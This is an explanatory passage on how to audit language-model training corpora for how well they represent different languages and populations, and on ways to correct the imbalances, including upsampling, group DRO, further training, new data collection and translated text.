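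Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check the AAL classifier by reading texts from five bands of its probability scores. Multiplying the number of documents in each band by the share the readers confirmed gives an estimate of how many really contain AAL.

| Classifier's probability | Documents in C4 | Confirmed by readers | Estimated AAL documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,743 |
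| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,687 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,585 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| 0.9 or higher | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |
| Total | 60,204 | 42.1% | 25,328 |

Of the roughly 60,200 documents that the classifier scored at 0.5 or higher, only about 25,300 (42%) contain AAL. The readers confirmed AAL in about 34% of the texts they saw, but using that figure without the weights would give too low an estimate, because most of those texts came from the small, high-probability bands, where the classifier did worse.

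The estimate is also less precise than it could have been. Only about 105 of the 1,054 texts the readers judged came from the lowest band, which supplies three-quarters of the estimated total. If the texts in each band were drawn at random, the margin of error is roughly 4,100 documents either way. A simple random sample of the same size would have had a margin of about 1,800. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a result that stratified sampling always outperforms simple random sampling, but this assumes that each group's share of the sample matches its share of the population. Deas and colleagues had a reason not to sample proportionally, since earlier studies had counted only documents that scored 0.8 or higher.

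A larger problem is that the correction removes false positives but does not add the documents that the classifier missed. Because the classifier chooses among several labels, AAL can be the most likely label even when its probability is below 0.5, and this seems to be true of about 220,000 of the 280,604 documents it flagged in C4. Nobody has checked these documents. The total would rise to about 47,000 if 10% of them contain AAL, and to nearly 125,000 if 45% do.

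C4 also has about 365 million other documents, for which the classifier assigned a higher probability to another label. If one in a thousand of those contains AAL, the classifier missed about 365,000 documents, more than it flagged. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only one of them on average, so checking for missed documents this way takes a lot of reading. Researchers could instead sample more heavily from the kinds of page where AAL is likely, such as forums, and weight the results to correct for this.

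### Auditing Chinese text through its tokens

Another way to audit a very large corpus is to train a tokenizer on a small part of it. Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pairs, so any phrase repeated often enough becomes a token. In 2024, people noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary were phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites, which suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer contained many of them.

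Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, looked for such phrases in 11 open Chinese corpora and six yearly snapshots of the Chinese text in Common Crawl. They sampled a small part of each, trained a tokenizer on it and counted the tokens. A language model then sorted the tokens into six categories with the help of web search results, and agreed with experts' labels 97% of the time on a test set. Tokens outside the normal content category counted as "pollution". In a trial on one corpus, auditing a 0.25% sample was 148 times as fast as auditing the full corpus, and the category shares differed by about 4% in relative terms.

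Pollution was 0.5% in the WuDao corpus, 25.4% in mC4 and 83.4% in OSCAR. In Common Crawl's Chinese text, it rose from 38.0% in 2025 to 79.5% in 2026, mostly because of adult content.

These figures cover only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so they don't mean that four-fifths of Chinese web text is spam. Most common Chinese words have one or two characters, while phrases that spam sites repeat many times tend to become long tokens. The categories are also broad, since "pollution" includes the name of a popular video game and the phrase "watch online". The large differences between corpora are still probably real, because Zhang and colleagues measured every corpus the same way.

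The method finds frequent content, so it is poorly suited to finding small groups. The 0.25% sample missed 23% of the tokens found in the full corpus, most of them presumably rare. The audit also measures how clean a corpus is, but it doesn't identify which people wrote the rest of the text.

### Inferring a closed corpus from its tokenizer

Most leading developers keep their corpora secret, but some publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the order of a tokenizer's merges reveals the mix of text it was trained on.

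For example, suppose that a tokenizer was built from English and Spanish only, and α is the share of English. In samples of equal size, "th" occurs 30 times in English and once in Spanish, "de" occurs 5 and 25 times, and "in" occurs 20 and 6 times. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "de", then "th" must have been at least as frequent in the mixture:

30α + 1(1 − α) ≥ 5α + 25(1 − α)

This requires α, the English share of the text, to be at least 0.49. If the tokenizer merged "de" before "in", the same calculation requires α to be at most 0.56, so English supplied between 49% and 56% of the text. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, which narrow the range much further. Because the samples never match the original text exactly, the method finds the mixture that violates these inequalities least.

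In tests on tokenizers built from known mixtures of 112 languages, the typical error was about 0.01 percentage points per language. The error was over 1 point for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because these share most of their vocabulary. In a test with ten languages, it rose to nearly 2 points when the samples came from Wikipedia and the tokenizer had been built from other web text.

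Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5's. They estimated that the text for the tokenizer of the first two generations of Claude was 58% computer code, 39% English and 4% other languages. But a developer can build a tokenizer from one mix of text and train the model on another. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, while Hayase and colleagues estimated that they made up 23% of the text for its tokenizer. Anthropic has kept its tokenizers private since Claude 3, so outsiders can't make these estimates for its later models.

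### Inferring a closed corpus from what a model writes

Outsiders can also have a model generate a lot of text and classify the results. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, added a correction for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of book passages and mistakes 10% of web passages for books. If it labels 24% of a model's output as books, the true share *s* satisfies

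0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.24

so *s* is 20%. With more than two categories, the method solves several such equations at once. Unlike the AAL correction, this one also allows for the passages the classifier missed, because it uses passages whose true source is known.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on open models with published mixtures. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true mixture, where 100% is a perfect match. With six broad categories, the overlap was 94% for OLMo 1B and 95% for Llama 7B. With 87 programming languages, it was 30%.

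High overlap can hide large errors in the small categories, which matter most for representativeness. For OLMo 1B, the method estimated that Wikipedia made up 2.0% of the corpus when the true figure was 0.1%, and that Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, made up 0.1% when the true figure was 2.9%. Web text made up 81.1% of that corpus, so a guess of "all web" would have scored 81%. For OLMo 2, the same guess would have scored 95.5%, better than the method's 89.2%.

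Luo and colleagues add that post-training may change a model's output so much that it no longer reflects the corpus. The best-known closed models are available only after post-training, so estimates for them would be doubtful.

### How well a model predicts people from different places

Researchers can also test how well a model predicts text from different populations, without examining the corpus. The usual measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

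Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, collected English tweets posted within 25 kilometres of airports, covering 927 local populations in 130 countries. To keep the topics similar, they built each test text from 250 tweets, one for each of 250 common words such as "money" and "school". This gave them 86,186 texts of about 3,900 words each. They tested three sizes of BLOOM and three sizes of OPT, Meta's family of English models.

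The table gives average perplexity for selected countries, in standard deviations from the average for all the texts. Negative numbers mean the model predicts a country's tweets better than average.

| Country | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Kenya | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
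| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Mostly the same places were hard to predict for both families of models, with correlations above 0.8 between the families, except for the smallest BLOOM model. Larger models did not perform more evenly across places. Neither a country's population nor its income per person explained the differences, and the models did not do better on places with more international air travel. The results also seem stable over time. When Dunn and colleagues split the texts from 153 well-covered places by date, at most five places differed significantly between the two periods, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

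The meaning of these differences is less clear. High perplexity could come from unfamiliar grammar or local names, as Dunn and colleagues acknowledge, or from words from other languages. Some countries' tweets may also be harder for any model to predict. Training a model on equal amounts of text from each country would help to distinguish this from a skew in the corpus. People who tweet in English near an airport may differ from most residents, especially where English is mainly a foreign language. Lower perplexity also does not guarantee more useful answers.

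The models date from 2022 and have at most 3 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. To repeat the test on a closed model, researchers would need the probabilities it assigns to text they supply, which chat services generally don't provide. Outsiders have to test the model's answers instead, by setting tasks in different language varieties or comparing the answers with survey responses.

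### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that mentions representative data. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system to be "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the standard is roughly that the data must be good enough for a stated use. A provider therefore has to name the population and the purpose before it can show that it complies.

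Article 10 applies to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed under their own name. It does not apply to a language model merely because it is large. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to comply, but if it builds the software on another company's language model, it probably can't inspect that model's pretraining corpus.

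Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it through amendments called the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, Article 10 will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields these systems cover. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

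Checking whether a dataset represents ethnic or religious groups may require information that European privacy law protects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act extend the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. This may make labelled data easier to audit, but it doesn't help auditors identify who wrote an anonymous web page.

The Act places a different duty on developers of general-purpose models, who must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main types of data, the large public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most text. They can give the amount of text in broad ranges and don't have to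 state each language's share. The summary could help a newspaper find out whether a company used its articles, but it isn't detailed enough to show how well a corpus covers Tamil or Welsh.

### Can an outsider carry out the procedure?

Developers of most models have not published enough information for an outsider to assess the corpus. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 families of models with downloadable weights against 24 criteria for describing pretraining. The criterion for the size of the training data was met by 37 releases, but only three met the criterion for its mix of subjects or sources, and only two met the criterion for its mix of languages. None met the criteria for outside access to the data or for overlap between training and test data.

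Newer releases are not consistently better documented. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the number of criteria met fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed the share of training data from each named source, but Meta's later reports gave only broader categories. The score for DeepSeek's models fell from 6 to 3 out of 24.

Outsiders can sometimes find the information even when a release fails a criterion. None of the 14 releases that Islam and Zaman class as open source met the criterion for describing languages, but all 14 met the one for replicable data, so outsiders can often count the languages themselves. Developers can also report more. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the number of tokens from each source, how many times the model was trained on them and their share of the training data,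 as well as the sources that its developers left out.

Outsiders can therefore complete more of the procedure for some models than for others. For models with open corpora, such as OLMo and BLOOM, they can complete all five steps, though they still have to guess who wrote most of the text. When a developer publishes only the weights, outsiders can measure perplexity and examine the tokenizer, but can only estimate what the corpus contains. For the leading closed models, they can test whether a model works for a population, but not whether its training data match that population.

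Developers could allow an audit without publishing the whole corpus. They could report token counts by language and source after filtering, and let independent researchers read a random sample of documents. In a sample of 10,000, a group that wrote 0.1% of the corpus's documents would have about ten. That would show roughly how common the group's writing is, but researchers would need a larger sample from sources likely to contain its writing to judge whether the corpus covers the group's ordinary language.

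## Ways to correct an unrepresentative corpus

When an audit shows that a corpus has little text in a language, the cheapest remedy is to train on that text more often. Developers can also train a finished model further on that language, collect new text and speech, or generate artificial text.

### Sampling small languages more often

Developers usually decide how often to draw text from each language with the formula

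pᵢ = nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α

Here nᵢ is the amount of text in language *i*, and α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 every language keeps its natural share, and at α = 0 all languages get equal shares, as *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026) explains for recordings of Chinese dialects. Suppose one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%. At α = 0.5 the formula takes square roots, so the smaller language's share becomes

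√1 / (√99 + √1) = 1/10.95 ≈ 9.1%

The table gives the results for a corpus of one trillion tokens and a model that trains on one trillion tokens in total.

| α | Smaller language's share of training | Passes over its text | Larger language's text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 81% |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 51% |

At moderate values the larger language loses little, but the model has to train on the smaller language's text many times. After enough passes it overfits, meaning it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting new text in that language.

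*UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) shows how much repetition upsampling small languages can cause. Well-known multilingual models from 2019 to 2021 used a sampling exponent α between 0.3 and 0.7. In the mC4 corpus, English has about 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. Setting α to 0.3 cuts that ratio to about 31, but a training run of a trillion tokens then repeats the smallest languages' text more than 100 times. In the paper's experiments, the largest model overfitted most on Yoruba.

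UniMax instead divides training equally among languages, but limits the number of passes over any one language's data. Suppose three languages have 100, 10 and 1 billion tokens, the limit is four passes, and the model will train on 60 billion tokens. An equal share would be 20 billion, but four passes over the smallest language provide only 4 billion, so the other two get 28 billion each. In Chung and colleagues' tests, models trained this way did better than those trained with a fixed α.

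Developers can probably repeat scarce text more times than they used to think. Earlier research had found that about four passes do little harm when the whole corpus repeats. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on a small amount of one kind of text mixed with plenty of fresh text of another kind. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose to between 15 and 20 in longer training runs. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss. The models had at most 805 million parameters, and the scarce text was usually German, which is cleaner on the web than text in most languages that really have little of it.

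In another of their experiments, training on roughly the best tenth of a set of English web pages gave a loss of 2.33, while training repeatedly on the best hundredth gave 2.80. If the same holds for small languages, a strict quality filter could do them more harm than good.

### What developers do now

The strength of the correction varies widely. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses α = 0.3, which leaves English with only 5.68% of the training text when there are 200 languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of Southeast Asian languages, uses a much milder correction that lowers English from 94.3% to 89.7%.

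Other developers change the mixture during training. *mmBERT* (2025) lowers α from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, and adds smaller languages late so that the model trains on their text no more than about five times. *Marco-MoE* (2026) adds nine languages, including Bengali and Nepali, after 4.1 trillion of its 5.1 trillion training tokens. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, however, models trained on the languages in stages ended with about the same loss on non-English text as models trained on all of them from the start. Adding languages late may still help limit repetition.

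That study also advises developers to focus on finding and cleaning text in small languages instead of rebalancing. When total training was held fixed, raising the share of English did not noticeably hurt the other languages until English passed about 40%. In *ÜberWeb* (2026), which takes a similar approach, the data-curation company DatologyAI gave languages other than English just 7.75% of the training tokens and relied on careful selection of the text.

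Some developers decide against rebalancing because it worsens performance in high-resource languages. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that lowering α from 0.7 to 0.3 improved perplexity in a low-resource language from 3.55 to 3.22, but worsened it in one high-resource language from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared more about the high-resource languages, so they left the low-resource ones at their natural shares.

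### Training for the worst-off group

A training program can adjust the shares according to how well the model is doing, instead of fixing them in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest group loss, rather than the average loss as in ordinary training. After each round, the program multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's loss and η is a small step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

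In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues applied a related method to topics. They trained models on a mixture of news and Yelp reviews and tested them only on reviews, where their method lowered perplexity by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) uses the same principle to improve translation for the language pair on which the model performs worst.

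The method can go badly wrong when some groups are harder to predict than others for reasons that training cannot change. Suppose two languages start with equal weights, one always has a loss of 3 and the other a loss of 2, and η is 0.1. After 50 rounds, the ratio of their weights is e⁵ to 1, so the harder language has 99.3% of the weight, even if its loss can't go any lower.

*CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in speech recognition. Spanish had long recordings, which produce a high loss, so group DRO gave it extra weight even though it was one of the languages the model recognised best. Group DRO raised the average error in all 14 combinations of languages, data and models, and raised the error on the worst-performing language in seven of them.

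The modified method slows the growth of weights that are already large and compares batches of similar length. It lowered the worst language's error in all 14 cases. In the best case, the share of wrong characters fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, which still leaves the transcript unusable.

*DoReMi* (2023) accounts for some sources being harder to predict than others by comparing a small model's loss on each source with a reference model's. The difference measures how much the small model could still improve on that source. *DoReMi* uses these differences to set each source's share of the training data for a large model.

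Developers have to name the groups before they can use any of these methods. If they treat Arabic as one group, a model can do well on it overall and still fail speakers of Moroccan Arabic. Like importance weighting, these methods can't help a group with no text in the corpus.

### Further training on Québec French

A developer who has some text in a missing language variety can also continue training an existing model on it. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) tested this in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help*, using nine open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their Québec French corpus has 86.7 million tokens. The formal part is literature, Wikipedia articles and news, and the informal part is mostly web forums, with some social media and transcribed speech. They trained each model on 30 million tokens, once with only formal text and once with only informal text.

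In the main test, a model chooses the meaning of a Québec expression from ten definitions. The table shows results for CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, which gained the most. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the last five rows are for standard French.

| Test | Before | After formal text | After informal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Québec expressions | 27.5 | 35.7 | 28.2 |
| Québec grammar | 89.2 | 89.9 | 88.5 |
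| Reading comprehension | 56.2 | 37.7 | 38.9 |
| Opinions in film reviews | 50.4 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 35.5 | 41.0 | 40.7 |
| Opinions in other texts | 25.4 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| Average of these four | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.2 |

CroissantLLM's reading comprehension score fell by 18.5 points after training on formal text, but its average score fell by only 1.7 because other scores rose. The reading test has just 178 yes-or-no questions. Under its scoring method, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 38 if that answer was right 60% of the time. CroissantLLM may therefore have started to favour one answer, which would be less serious than losing the ability to understand a text.

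Mixing standard French back into training raised the reading score from 40.8 to as much as 50.1 without reducing knowledge of Québec expressions. The score for film reviews fell, so the change again did not show in the average.

After extra training on formal text, the other models gained at most 1.5 points on Québec expressions, and the two with the highest starting scores got worse. Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 39.1 to 36.9, and its original score was higher than any of the nine models achieved after the training. Khan and colleagues used a method that makes only small changes to a model, so heavier training might help the strong models more.

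Informal text lowered the score on Québec expressions in eight of the nine models, although it is probably closer to how people in Québec talk. To find out which sources mattered, the researchers left out one type at a time and kept the total at 30 million tokens. Without literature, CroissantLLM's score fell from 33.7 to 28.3, close to where it had started. Without Wikipedia, which is twice as large as the literature, the score was 33.8. Doubling the amount of mixed text to 60 million tokens added only 0.1 points.

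Khan and colleagues suggest that the literary texts, which are old enough to be out of copyright, contain the traditional expressions in the test. If so, a test of current slang might favour the forums. They also found that leaving out the literary texts gave the best perplexity on Québec French but the worst score on its expressions, so a developer relying on perplexity alone would have removed the most useful source.

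### Collecting new text and speech

Only new data collection can represent people who had no chance of appearing in a web corpus. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). Covering every district gives the project something like a sampling frame, which web crawls lack. At 150 words a minute, the recordings would contain about 1.35 billion words. That is far smaller than a corpus of trillions of words, but much of it would be everyday speech that people rarely put online.

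On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation and Masakhane, an African language-technology community. The coalition aims to enable 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in current models to use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The members plan to build shared data under open licences, measure progress, turn the data into working tools and protect people's privacy.

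Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic told the Associated Press that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". The coalition's members have not yet settled how it will run, and they have set no level of accuracy at which a language would count as served. One member, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), said in a statement on joining that it wants developers to test their systems on low-resource languages and open them to local communities.

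In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the members promise to gather data with consent, support local ownership and make non-proprietary data "open to every builder". These promises can conflict, because once a community has released recordings under an open licence, it can no longer choose who uses them or ask for a share of the profits. Mozilla Data Collective, another member, runs a platform where communities can share datasets on their own terms.

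Some communities would rather keep their language out of commercial models. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition from recordings that Māori speakers had given it, and has declined to share them with large technology companies. Communities may want to protect sacred stories, or fear that outsiders will sell their language back to them. The coalition's commitment mentions consent and data sovereignty, but not how to treat a refusal or who can refuse when speakers disagree. If developers respect a refusal, their corpus will remain unrepresentative of that language, which seems acceptable.

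### Translated and artificial text

Machine translation can produce far more text than any collection project. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. The resulting corpus has 182 times as much Maltese text as the largest comparable corpus of original web text, and 153 times as much Irish. The large translation models alone used about 3.1 million GPU-hours.

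To test translated training data, researchers trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated or original text. In Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher on standard tests. In Norwegian, the models trained on original text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. English web pages rarely explain Norwegian television or folk sayings, and translating those pages doesn't add that knowledge.

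Idahl and colleagues note that the 15% gain may come entirely from the quality of the English pages, since the original text had gone through weaker filters. Many of the standard tests are also translations from English, which favours models trained on translated text. The researchers did not test the smallest languages, such as Maltese, where translation adds the most.

Translated text seems to work best when models are trained on original text afterwards. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) trained small models on 4.8 billion tokens of machine-translated Tamil and then on 2.5 billion tokens of original Tamil. These models predicted new Tamil text better than the best model trained on 5 billion original tokens, even though the translation system was very poor, scoring 4.6 out of 100 on a standard measure. Detecting toxic language required more original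 text, probably because insults depend on local culture. Simplifying the English before translating it reduced the number of different words from 12.7 million to 9.6 million and made the models worse. *TransBERT* (2026) reports a similar result for Basque, where adding translated text to original text helped, but replacing original text with it did not improve results.

Translations also carry traces of the source language. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) trained models on English translated from 24 languages and found that models with similar source languages learned similar kinds of English. The paper adds that much of the web text in small languages is already machine-translated, so developers who collect more of it may unknowingly be collecting content translated from English.

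A model can also write new text directly, but *TopXGen* (2025) points out that the model must already know the language fairly well. The method is therefore least useful where text is scarcest. It can also eliminate rare forms. Suppose speakers use a local word 10% of the time and a more common synonym 90% of the time. A model that writes at temperature 0.5 will use the local word in 1.2% of cases:

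0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.012

If a second model learns from that text and writes at the same temperature, the figure falls to about 0.015%.

Artificial text can also increase variety if developers design it for that purpose. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) altered text in large languages such as Italian and Hindi, using rules that imitate how dialects differ in sounds, endings and small grammatical words. They then trained two models to translate the altered text into English and tested them on 49 related languages and dialects. For Romance languages that one of the models had translated badly, scores rose by an average of 11.5 points on a 100-point scale. Random changes to letters and words raised them by only 0.6 points. Scores for languages that the models already translated well rose little or fell, much as in the Québec study.

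### What should a correction aim for?

People who agree that a corpus is unrepresentative may still disagree about what should replace it. One option is to give each language a share of the text proportional to its number of speakers. Each person then has equal influence on what the model writes by default, and no developer has to decide whose language deserves extra. This is a strong argument for using proportional shares when a model is meant to describe a population. It does not justify keeping the web's own proportions, which give English far more than its speakers' share.

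Another aim is for the model to work equally well for everyone. A parent who asks about a child's fever in Kinyarwanda needs a correct answer as much as one who asks in English, however few people speak the language. *Polyglot-Lion* (2026), a speech recogniser for Singapore, gives each of its four languages the same share of the training data, but equal data will not produce equal performance because some languages are harder to learn. In one test by Bartelds and colleagues, with one hour of recordings for each of six languages, an ordinary model got 90% of characters wrong in Japanese against an average of 26%. Developers could also reach equality by making the model worse in English, which would help nobody. A minimum standard for every language is therefore easier to defend than strict equality.

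A community can also have its own model. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of models centred on Arabic. Their developers raised the share of Arabic, English web text and mathematics near the end of training, which improved average scores by 5 to 9%. With a separate model, a community can choose the tokenizer, the sources and the people who judge the answers, and can keep its data private. Its language also doesn't have to share space in the model with a hundred others.

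This works best for languages with plenty of text. Longpre and colleagues found that repetition is hard to avoid even in Hindi and Swahili, and a model trained only on a small language also misses what it could have learned from other languages. In the Québec study, the best model for regional expressions was a large general one with no adaptation. A community with little text will probably do better by taking an open multilingual model and training it further on data that the community keeps to itself, although the resulting model inherits the original developer's tokenizer and many of the original model's defaults.
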